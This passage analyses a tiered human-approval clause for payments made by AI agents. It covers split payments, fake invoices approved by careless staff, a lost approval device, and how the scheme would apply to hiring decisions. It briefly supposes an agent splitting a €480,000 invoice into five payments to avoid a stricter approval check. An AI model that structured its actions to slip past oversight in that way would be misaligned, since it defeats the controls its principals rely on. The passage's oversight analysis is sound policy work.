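An agent that splits the invoice into five payments of €96,000 to the same supplier gains nothing, because paragraph 2 adds them together. A fraudster with five accounts in five names could still avoid the stricter check, because each payment would be in the medium category and need only one device. A daily total for all new payees would close most of that gap, but it would also require more checks on days when a company takes on several suppliers.

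The clause helps less when the invoice is fake and both approvals are real. The manager and the clerk sign on their own devices, and their signatures correctly cover the fraudster's account number. Paragraph 3 gives them a supplier file that the agent cannot edit, and checking the account number against it would reveal the fraud. If they skip the check but write in the note that they made it, the bank has everything the clause requires and the company bears the loss. The company could discipline them for the false note. But if the company had sent the clerk sixty requests that day, paragraph 4 would stop it from recovering the money from the clerk.

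If the manager loses their phone on the day a genuine €480,000 payment is due, they must use a spare bank token with its own screen or go to a branch, and the supplier may be paid a day late. A company that can't accept that delay can enrol a spare token in advance for perhaps a hundred euros.

The scale works less well outside payments. A job rejection can seriously harm a person, which would put it in the high category. The reviewer with four hundred applications would then have to give an attested approval and write a note for each one, and would have less time to read them. For decisions like these, a regulator would do better to limit the reviewer's workload and test whether the reviewer notices bad rankings than to require a fingerprint for each decision.
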